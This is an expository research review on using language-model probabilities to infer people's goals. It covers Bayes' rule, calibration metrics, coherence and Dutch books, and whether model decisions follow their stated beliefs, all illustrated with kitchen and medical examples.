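# Calibration and Bayesian coherence of language-model probabilities about people's goals

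## Inferring a goal with probabilities from a language model

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A waiter does it on hearing "something light, I have a meeting at two", and an AI assistant has to do it whenever a request could have several purposes behind it. One way is to give each candidate purpose a probability and revise the probabilities as the person goes on talking and choosing. For a long time, researchers built such assistants mainly for small, closed tasks, where somebody had written down the possible purposes in advance. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, seem to remove that limit because they can put almost any purpose into a sentence. They also compute probabilities as part of their ordinary operation, but it is much less clear that these are the probabilities the assistant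 needs.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal statement of the problem as a two-player game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human sees at the start. Both know a prior distribution over θ, and each sees what the other does. If θ encodes the human's wish for coffee in the morning, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee, not when it gets coffee itself. Later authors call games of this kind assistance games.

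The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn θ, by watching or asking, and gives the human a reason to teach the robot, even when teaching is an inefficient way to get the coffee made. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the environment and the robot's belief, meaning its probability distribution over θ. Under these strategies, what the human has said and done affects the robot's choices only through that distribution, so errors in the distribution directly affect the robot's behaviour. The usual training for chat assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has no comparable way to represent uncertainty about goals. It rewards single responses that human raters like, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this discourages an assistant from asking clarifying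 questions or hedging.

The rules of the 2016 game include the set of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues report that most implementations had around ten goals or fewer. Their own game has more than $10^{400}$, each one a house that somebody might want to build in the video game Minecraft, and their assistant still learned to help with houses that were absent from its training. So an assistant can learn to help even when the set of goals is very large. But every goal in their game is a filled-in grid of blocks, which the program draws from a distribution that the designers fixed beforehand, so no player can have a goal outside that distribution.

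People often add and change goals during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) describes a shopper who begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question, and later names brands. Nobody could have listed these goals before the conversation, and the shopper did not have all of them at the start. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the single θ with a set of goals, each written as an ordinary sentence, that can be added or removed at each turn. The reward is the number of active goals the assistant satisfies. They call this an open-universe assistance game. Exact inference in it is intractable, and their system, GOOD, uses a language model to approximate each step. They do not claim that GOOD is optimal.

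Assigning probabilities to sentences is awkward because the alternatives must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. "Vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy" can both hold at once, so the probabilities in an open-universe game have to range over whole sets of goals. An open conversation also never guarantees that the alternatives cover every possibility.

### Bayes' rule and log-odds

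Write $g$ for a goal hypothesis, a candidate description of what the person wants, and $e$ for a piece of evidence such as an utterance. Bayes' rule is

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}.$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence. $P(e \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would say or do what was observed. $P(g \mid e)$ is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the evidence. The sum in the denominator runs over all the goals considered and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

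Suppose a kitchen assistant considers two goals a person might have, cocoa and noodles. It is nearly lunchtime, so noodles start with the higher probability. Then the person says, "I'd like something sweet."

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the utterance | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cocoa | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0060 | 0.81 |
| noodles | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 0.19 |

Both likelihoods are tiny because a person with either goal could say countless things besides this exact sentence. Multiplying both by a hundred would not change the posterior, because only their ratio matters, and that ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of cocoa.

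A second form of the rule makes this plainer. For two goals $A$ and $B$,

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}.$$

The left side is the posterior log-odds, and the terms on the right are the prior log-odds and the weight of the evidence. In base-10 logarithms, the assistant starts at −0.37 and the utterance adds 1, giving 0.63, which is again a probability of 0.81. If the person then says something else that a cocoa-drinker is ten times as likely to say as someone with the other goal, the log-odds rise by another 1 and the probability of cocoa rises to about 0.98. But the likelihood of the second utterance must be conditional on the first. A person who repeats the same words for a listener who didn't hear them would do so under either goal, so the repetition adds almost nothing.

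A person's wording can give evidence about their goals beyond what their choice of object shows. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also an expensive one. A system that considered only the chosen flight might infer a taste for expensive flights. But a traveller with that taste could well have said "the expensive flight", so the wording suggests a preference for the airline. The likelihood in the paper's model is a weighted mixture of one part for speakers who only want the right flight booked today and another for speakers who describe their general preferences.

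The rule gives probabilities only to goals included in the sum. If the person in the kitchen wants an orange, and that goal was left out, the rule still gives cocoa a probability of 0.81.

### Where a language model enters

A designer who wants to apply this calculation to open-ended goals can use a language model in four ways. The model can read the conversation so far and propose candidate goals, which determines which goals can receive a probability. It can estimate the prior, which is how probable each candidate is before the evidence is considered, such as how likely someone in this kitchen at noon is to want cocoa. It can also provide the likelihood if the designer puts a goal into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and measures how probable the utterance then becomes. Or, instead of calculating the posterior, the designer can show the model the whole conversation and ask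 for the posterior directly.

Small enough problems don't require a language model. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a flight-recommendation task in which a short program can compute the exact posterior over 624 possible sets of preferences. They point out that such a program can't handle shopping for real products, because the space of preferences is large and hard to specify formally. In those cases a designer has to rely on the language model's probabilities, with no exact answer to check them against.

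### Token and sequence probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the text so far it computes a score $z(v)$, the logit, for every token $v$ that could come next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp z(v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp z(v')}.$$

To generate text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Before the softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 it samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

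The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule. For a text $w$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$,

$$P(w \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

This product is the sequence probability. Suppose each word of the utterance from the kitchen is one token and the prompt states that the person wants cocoa. The model might give "I'd" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 after that, "something" 0.25, and "sweet" 0.8, for a product of 0.02. With noodles in the prompt, the first three probabilities might be the same and the last one 0.08, for a product of 0.002. The first three probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two products, so all the evidence comes from the final word.

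This cancellation helps when one utterance is scored under several goals, but it does not occur when the goals themselves are the texts being scored. "Cocoa" is one or two tokens and "a mug of hot cocoa with marshmallows" is several more, and each extra token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. A prior taken from the sequence probabilities of goal descriptions therefore partly reflects how long the descriptions are.

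### Four ways to read a probability

Sequence probability is the most direct of the four readings, but it requires the most access to the model. The designer supplies a text and needs the model's probability for each token in it, including tokens the model would rarely choose. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can get these probabilities. The computation grows with the number of candidates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

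A scored rating needs less. The designer poses a question with a few fixed answers, say a rating from 1 to 5 of how likely a cocoa-drinker is to ask for something sweet, and compares the probabilities of the five answer tokens at the point where the answer falls. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give the general definition. If $P(j)$ is the model's probability for answer $j$ at that point, the score of $j$ is

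$$b(j) = \frac{P(j)}{\sum_{j'} P(j')},$$

with the sum running over the permitted answers only, so that stray probability on other tokens drops out. What comes back is a distribution over ratings. A mean rating of 4.2 is still not a likelihood, and a designer who wants one has to decide how ratings translate into probabilities.

The third reading is verbalized confidence, where the designer asks for a probability and the model writes one, such as "70%". This works with any model that produces text. The fourth is frequency over repeated samples, where the designer asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. This also requires only ordinary access to the model, but it takes a large number of calls.

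The second and fourth readings provably agree on average if the draws come at temperature 1 and without filters. A model may write some words before its answer, and these vary from run to run. Given any such opening, the chance that the run ends in answer $j$ is exactly $b(j)$, so the mean of $b(j)$ over the openings equals the long-run frequency of $j$. Sun and Zhang checked this by asking GPT-4o to choose between two brands of nappies, or neither, 1,000 times at each of 16 prices. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable demand curves, but counting choices was noisier and would have needed about 24 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

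Counting samples is impractical when events are rare. Estimating a likelihood of 0.002 to within a tenth of its value takes around 50,000 samples for a single utterance under a single goal.

Designers may have to count anyway, because companies do not always release token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation of the OpenAI models on its cloud service lists log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) among the features not supported by reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series, but a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained log-probabilities after switching the reasoning off. Providers that return log-probabilities usually do so for only the few most probable tokens at each position, as Huang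 and colleagues note. This is often enough for a rating from 1 to 5, but not for an improbable sentence, whose tokens will mostly fall outside the list.

### Why the readings disagree

The four readings can give very different probabilities, so the choice among them affects the result. Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly. At temperature 0.2, the model named Chicago O'Hare in all 300 separate requests for a single destination. At temperature 1, it named O'Hare in 97% of cases and Chicago's other airport, Midway, in the rest. When asked for a full distribution in words, it spread the probability over about 35 airports in one answer. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the results of the two methods were more than 0.6 apart at both temperatures.

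Low temperature explains only a little of this gap. Dividing the logits by 0.2 raises the ratio between two options to the fifth power, which turns a 60–40 split into 88–12, but the gap was nearly as wide at temperature 1, where the logits are not rescaled. Huang and colleagues interpret a single choice as the model's best guess and the verbalized distribution as its beliefs over all the outcomes. Their study measures whether the distributions are reproducible, so it doesn't show which of the two is closer to where people from Indianapolis actually go.

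*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) offers an explanation for gaps of this kind. Suppose a coin lands heads somewhat more than half the time. When a model continues a story about the coin, its probabilities will follow the habits of writers, who may mention heads more often than heads occurs. When a model that has learned to forecast well must name the outcome, it should put nearly all its probability on heads, because always guessing heads is right most often. Only when the model is asked for the probability itself should it give the coin's actual bias. A model could therefore do all three tasks correctly and give a different number for each.

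Earlier researchers had treated such gaps as a fault. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites Hu and Levy's 2023 finding that a model's answers to questions about language differ from its underlying token probabilities, and that the gap grows as the question becomes less like next-word prediction. In one example, Hu and Levy compare the model's next-word probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answer when asked which word is most likely to follow. Wagner and Abend reply that the two shouldn't be expected to match, because the first is an estimate of how often writers use each word, while the second is a prediction, which should put almost all of its probability on "are". That seems right for this example, but it leaves open which of the numbers a designer should use in Bayes' rule.

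Verbalized numbers are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that verbalized confidences mostly fall between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of 5. Rounding to the nearest 5% would turn both likelihoods in the kitchen example, 0.02 and 0.002, into zero, and the tenfold difference in evidence would be lost.

Researchers disagree on which reading to trust more. Wagner and Abend argue that explicit reports are the only theoretically sound way to get probabilities of events, though they concede that current models often report them badly. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a review by Steyvers and Peters found stated confidence less reliable than confidence recovered from token probabilities, and more prone to overconfidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* mentions the opposite result for opinion surveys, where distributions stated in words came closer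 to those of real populations. Sun and Zhang found that stated choice probabilities differed markedly from those implied by the model's own choices, and concluded that stated probabilities cannot substitute for the implied ones. But they treated the model's choices as the truth to recover. An assistant has to infer a person's goal, so a reading that perfectly predicts the model's choices may still be wrong about the user.

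### Strings and states of the world

Several of these disagreements arise because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, while inferring a goal requires probabilities of states of the world, such as this person wanting cocoa.

More than one string can usually express the same state. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a clinical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. The two phrases might get probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 under one wording of the prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under an equivalent wording, but the total is 0.60 both times. Adding the probabilities of synonyms removes this difference between wordings, but someone must first decide which phrases belong together. Wagner and Abend, for example, ask where a string like "probably heads" should go. The sum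 is also still a probability of phrases rather than of the state, so Dixon's example includes a further step, fitted on cases with known answers, that converts the 0.60 for urgent phrases into a probability of 0.51 for the urgent state.

Grouping also cannot correct a bias in what people choose to write. Wagner and Abend note that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalises the general point by treating a speaker's beliefs about the world as a hidden variable that never appears in the training text. Even an ideal model therefore learns a distribution over texts averaged across all the speakers who might have written them. *Are language models rational?* (2024) concludes that a model's internal states directly reflect the text it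 learned from, not the world that the text describes.

This difference matters less for the likelihood than for the prior and the posterior. The evidence in the likelihood is text, such as a person saying "I'd like something sweet", and a language model learns to estimate something close to how often people say such things. It is an open question whether including a goal in the prompt narrows that estimate from all speakers to speakers with that goal. The prior and the posterior are probabilities of the goal itself, so the designer needs a further reason to treat a probability of text as a probability about the person.

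## Calibration, coherence and acting on stated beliefs

A designer who puts a language model's number into Bayes' rule treats it as the probability that a person has some goal. This can go wrong in at least three ways. The number may be poorly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often people in that situation have that goal. It may be incoherent with other numbers from the same model. Or the model may choose actions that don't follow from the number it gave. Avoiding one of these failures doesn't guarantee avoiding another.

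### How the demands come apart

Suppose three in ten visitors to the kitchen want cocoa and the rest want noodles. A forecaster that gives every visitor 0.3 for cocoa and 0.7 for noodles, whatever they say, is perfectly calibrated, and its probabilities sum to 1, but it doesn't help distinguish the visitors who want cocoa from those who want noodles.

A second agent starts with a prior of 0.9 that a person wants cocoa. It hears the person say "I'd like something sweet", which a cocoa-drinker is ten times as likely to say as someone who wants another drink, and uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability to 0.99. The agent updates correctly and is coherent, but only 81% of the people who say this want cocoa.

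The opposite failure occurs in another kitchen, where visits come in four equally common kinds. The agent considers only the weather when asked about cocoa and only the clock when asked about noodles.

| Visit | True share wanting cocoa | Stated for cocoa | Stated for noodles | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold morning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| cold noon | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| warm morning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
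| warm noon | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The agent gives cocoa a 60% probability on cold days and noodles a 70% probability at noon. Visitors want each at those rates, so the agent is calibrated on each question. But on a cold day at noon, its two probabilities sum to 1.3. Because the agent is calibrated, the sums must average 1 over all visits. If they exceeded 1 every time, the agent would be overstating the probability of at least one goal on average.

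Calibration and coherence don't ensure that an agent acts on its probabilities. An agent could correctly and coherently assign a probability of 0.81 to cocoa being the person's goal, then start boiling noodles, even though either mistake would be equally bad. Another agent could have terrible probabilities and always act on them.

### Measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

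$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% and gets 24 right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends on how the tester draws the bins. A forecaster that always states the base rate also gets a perfect zero, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out.

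A proper scoring rule avoids the second problem. It is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is a penalty for giving a wrong probability. The first falls as the forecaster gets better at separating likely cases from unlikely ones. In the first kitchen, the base-rate forecaster scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose another forecaster listens and can sort visitors into a quarter who want cocoa with probability 0.9 and three quarters who want it with probability 0.1. It scores 0.09, although both forecasters have an ECE of zero. Researchers also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer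 has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

### Results on factual questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and found the largest ones well calibrated. They would not expect calibration if the model could not see the options first, because the probability would then spread over paraphrases of each answer. Replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. A designer who lists candidate goals as lettered options will often need a "none of the above" option, since the list may not contain what the person wants.

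Further training then damaged the calibration, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) recorded for GPT-4. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is a proper scoring rule, but some later methods optimise for preferred responses without one. Among three versions of the same Mistral model, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between responses, which was significantly miscalibrated. Some of the damage is easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that changing the temperature made their preference-trained models fairly well calibrated again on several tests, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated in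 words were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence earns a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random-guessing baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

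A model can also be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers to research questions in the top confidence band. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested the earlier GPT-5.2 on filling gaps in proofs and found that, at its highest confidence level, its confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks both differ, but it gives little reason to expect good calibration on facts to carry over to people's goals.

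### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can train for calibration directly when they know the right answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence $q$, and gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of $q$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals

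$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work here because the model would learn to give wrong answers deliberately. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0.

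Training with the Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.03 on multi-step questions with some of the evidence removed, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, ordinary training raised the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the Brier reward brought it down to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but an average error of 21 percentage points is still far from calibrated.

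Wang and colleagues found that part of this improvement can occur without the model getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Before such training, three models they examined gave confidences below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model's own sampled outputs) can only reward confidences that the model tries, so it hardly changes the rare low ones. When they applied the Brier reward to the model Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. The model was shifting among a few numbers it used often to match its average accuracy, which made it somewhat more like the forecaster that states the base rate. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Fine-tuning the model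 first on examples spread evenly over the range of confidences reduced ECE after the reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions, and raised AUROC on both.

### When nobody has recorded the goal

All these measures and rewards need an answer key. A person's goal usually has none, and designers have to choose a substitute.

In a simulation, the designer assigns each user a goal, as Qiu and colleagues did with flight preferences, so the model's probabilities can be compared exactly with the true goals. But this tests calibration against the designer's distribution of goals, which may differ from that of real users. With real users, the designer can compare the probabilities with what people later choose. That choice depends partly on what the assistant offered, and it seldom reveals the whole goal. For example, a shopper who takes the vanilla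 cake may have wanted lemon.

Another substitute is a panel of observers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that when experts disagree about the right label, the target should be the distribution of their answers, not the majority vote. Suppose ten people read "something light, I have a meeting at two", and six think the diner wants soup while four think salad. The majority vote is soup, and a model trained on many such votes learns to be nearly certain in cases where four readers in ten would disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) likewise trains models that grade responses to match the distribution of human preferences. For goals, though, this measures agreement with observers, who may be wrong about the diner. Even if 60% of readers guess soup, the share of such diners who want it may be different.

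Calibration is harder to define for goals that are still forming. The shopper in Ma and colleagues' example added "no dairy" only when the assistant asked a question, so before that there may have been no fact for a probability to match. A designer could instead have the model predict something that can be checked, such as whether the shopper would turn down a cake containing dairy at the end of the conversation. But the assistant's questions can change that outcome, so probabilities that are calibrated for an assistant that asks many questions may not be calibrated for one that asks few.

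### Dutch books

Coherence is easier to test because the test compares a model's probabilities only with one another. The classic test uses bets. An agent that gives a goal a probability of 0.6 should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if that is the goal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to one of two exclusive possibilities and 0.5 to the other. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.10, but only one can pay, so the agent loses at least ten cents. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1 and the possibilities covered every case, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the agent's probabilities violate the probability axioms.

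Incoherence also reduces accuracy, which matters even though an assistant doesn't take bets on its user's goals. Suppose an assistant assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Its two Brier scores add up to 0.41 if the first is true and 0.61 if the second is. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 gives totals of 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower, and therefore better, in both cases. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites the general result from the forecasting literature that, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better under a proper scoring rule, whatever the outcome.

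### Separate conversations and single dialogues

Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They wrote 30 scenarios from questions about future events, ten for each of three requirements: normalization (the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1), monotonicity (a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it contains) and extensionality (two descriptions of the same event get the same probability). Each model had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1.

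When each question had its own conversation, more than half the scenarios contained violations for almost every combination of model and requirement. Gemini gave 35% to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan by September 2026 and 88% to China doing neither, for a total of 123%. It also gave 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%. When the questions shared a single conversation, with earlier answers visible, violations became much rarer, falling to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

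The high rates should be discounted somewhat. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, so a one-point difference counts as much as a 23-point one. They also sampled at temperature 0.7, where the same question can produce different numbers on different runs. Some of the pairs are also not quite equivalent. For example, a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But these factors can't explain differences as large as the one in the Taiwan example.

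The low rates should also be given less weight, because a model that has its earlier answer of 35% in context only has to subtract from 100 to be coherent, even if the 35% was arbitrary. Filbry and colleagues call coherence within one dialogue the weaker hypothesis. They suggest that models have learned the elementary rules of probability but have no common representation that persists between conversations.

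Li and colleagues measured how large such violations are. They gave 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, to Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning, and to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked both models whether each label applied, whether it did not, and which of the three was right. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between repeated calls would produce. Qwen's were off by an average of 0.122 when it stated probabilities in words and 0.293 when Li and colleagues read them from its first token. With the first-token method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

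Jev's three separate probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, which also shows a calibration error. Exactly one label in three is correct, so a calibrated model's answers must average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. Li and colleagues could detect this error without knowing any of the correct labels. The same check works when users' goals are never recorded. If the candidate goals are mutually exclusive and their yes-or-no probabilities regularly sum to more than 1, the model must be overestimating some of them. The check can't show which ones, and it would miss the agent from the second kitchen, whose sums average exactly 1.

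A goal-inference system that asks about each candidate goal in a separate call resembles the separate conversations, where models did badly. Designers commonly divide each answer by the sum of the answers, but this mostly hides the inconsistency. In the Taiwan example, it turns 35% and 88% into 28% and 72%, although the second answer alone implied 12% for the blockade. Li and colleagues found that even after rescaling, the separate answers differed from the answers to "which label applies?" by an average of 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen's first-token reading.

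The designer can instead list all the candidates in one prompt and ask for a single distribution, which makes it easy to get probabilities that sum to 1. But then everything else in the prompt can influence them too. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%. An early wrong guess about the user might similarly affect later answers in the same dialogue, though Xu and colleagues did not test that.

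Likelihoods are a special case because they don't have to sum to a fixed total across goals. If a model is asked in separate calls for the probability of "something sweet" given cocoa and given noodles, it can answer with two high values or two low ones, and the two values don't contradict each other. Finding a contradiction requires comparing them with the model's prior and posterior.

### Whether decisions follow stated beliefs

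An assistant finally has to act, and it may do so on something other than the probabilities it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test for this without assuming what the model values. They allow any agent whose probabilities of choosing each action, $\lambda_a$, maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) - C(\lambda).$$

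Here $\theta$ is the unknown state, $x$ is the evidence, and $u$ is a utility function that the tester does not need to know. The term $C$ allows for randomness or a habitual preference for some default action. The evidence affects the choice only through the belief $P(\theta \mid x)$, which has two testable consequences.

One consequence is that the belief must be sufficient, meaning that once it is fixed, the choice of action should give no further information about the true state. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of heart disease, then diagnoses it in some and clears the others. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to have the disease more often, its decisions used information that the stated probability did not reflect. The optimal strategies in the assistance game treat the robot's belief as sufficient in this sense. The other consequence is that, as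 the stated probability of disease rises, choices must move towards the actions that are relatively more valuable when the disease is present. Yamin and colleagues prove that data meeting both conditions could always have come from a near-rational agent that held the stated beliefs. This does not prove that the model holds them, and a model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could meet both conditions.

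The study used four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. It drew 200 cases for each task, with five repetitions. The model gave a probability in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout, giving 16 combinations of model and task.

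Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations, though the size of the failure varied considerably. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others, with no measurable reduction in several combinations. Rounding may explain some of this, since a model that states 30% for both 27% and 33% can still decide the two cases differently. Recalibrating the stated probabilities to match frequencies did not remove the failures, so even calibrated probabilities did not fully account for the models' decisions here.

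The models did better on the direction of their choices. In nine combinations, choices clearly shifted the right way as the stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this condition but showed no clear shift, and Llama violated it on the fever task.

Yamin and colleagues also checked coherence on the same tasks. A patient's overall probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for, say, older and younger patients, weighted by how probable each age group is. The language models' probabilities usually deviated from this average much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies. The models whose decisions best followed their beliefs were not reliably more coherent.

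The study involved diagnoses and did not require anyone to infer what a patient wanted. If the pattern also holds for goals, it affects how to build an assistant. A designer can have ordinary code choose the action from the model's stated probabilities, which guarantees that the actions follow from them. But the code would then lack any information about the user that the model had picked up but not included in those probabilities.

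## The language model as a prior over goals

Bayes' rule needs a probability for each goal before the person has said anything. The kitchen example used 0.3 for cocoa and 0.7 for noodles, as if somebody had counted past visitors. Nobody has such counts for open-ended goals, but a language model can supply at least three different numbers to use instead.

### Three candidates for P(goal)

One candidate for the prior is the sequence probability of a goal's description, such as the probability of "hot cocoa" after the opening "The visitor wants". Another is the proposal frequency, or how often cocoa appears in the model's answers when it is asked many times what the visitor might want. The last is the stated weight, the percentage the model generates beside cocoa in a list of goals.

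With the same prompt and a temperature of 1, the first two are nearly the same, but a designer who counts samples can read them and group "cocoa" with "hot cocoa".

The stated weight can be very different from both. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts the gap between logits exceeded 14, making the favourite over a million times as probable as the alternative. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve the gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1. Newer models also sample poorly. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which scores how well 100 draws fit an intended distribution, GPT-5.4 scored 14% when the prompt named the distribution and 20% when the model had to infer it from context.

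Later training seems to cause much of this concentration. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on example responses preserved variety, while training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a factual test set, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. That may be fine for a factual question, but a question about what a stranger wants should usually get more than one answer.

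### The wording problem

Suppose the model continues "The visitor wants" with "noodles" at probability 0.30, "hot cocoa" at 0.20 and "a mug of cocoa" at 0.15. "Noodles" is the most probable string, but cocoa is the more probable goal, because its two phrasings add up to 0.35. If the designer lists only "hot cocoa" and "noodles" and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, cocoa gets 0.40. It gets 0.54 if the designer counts both phrasings.

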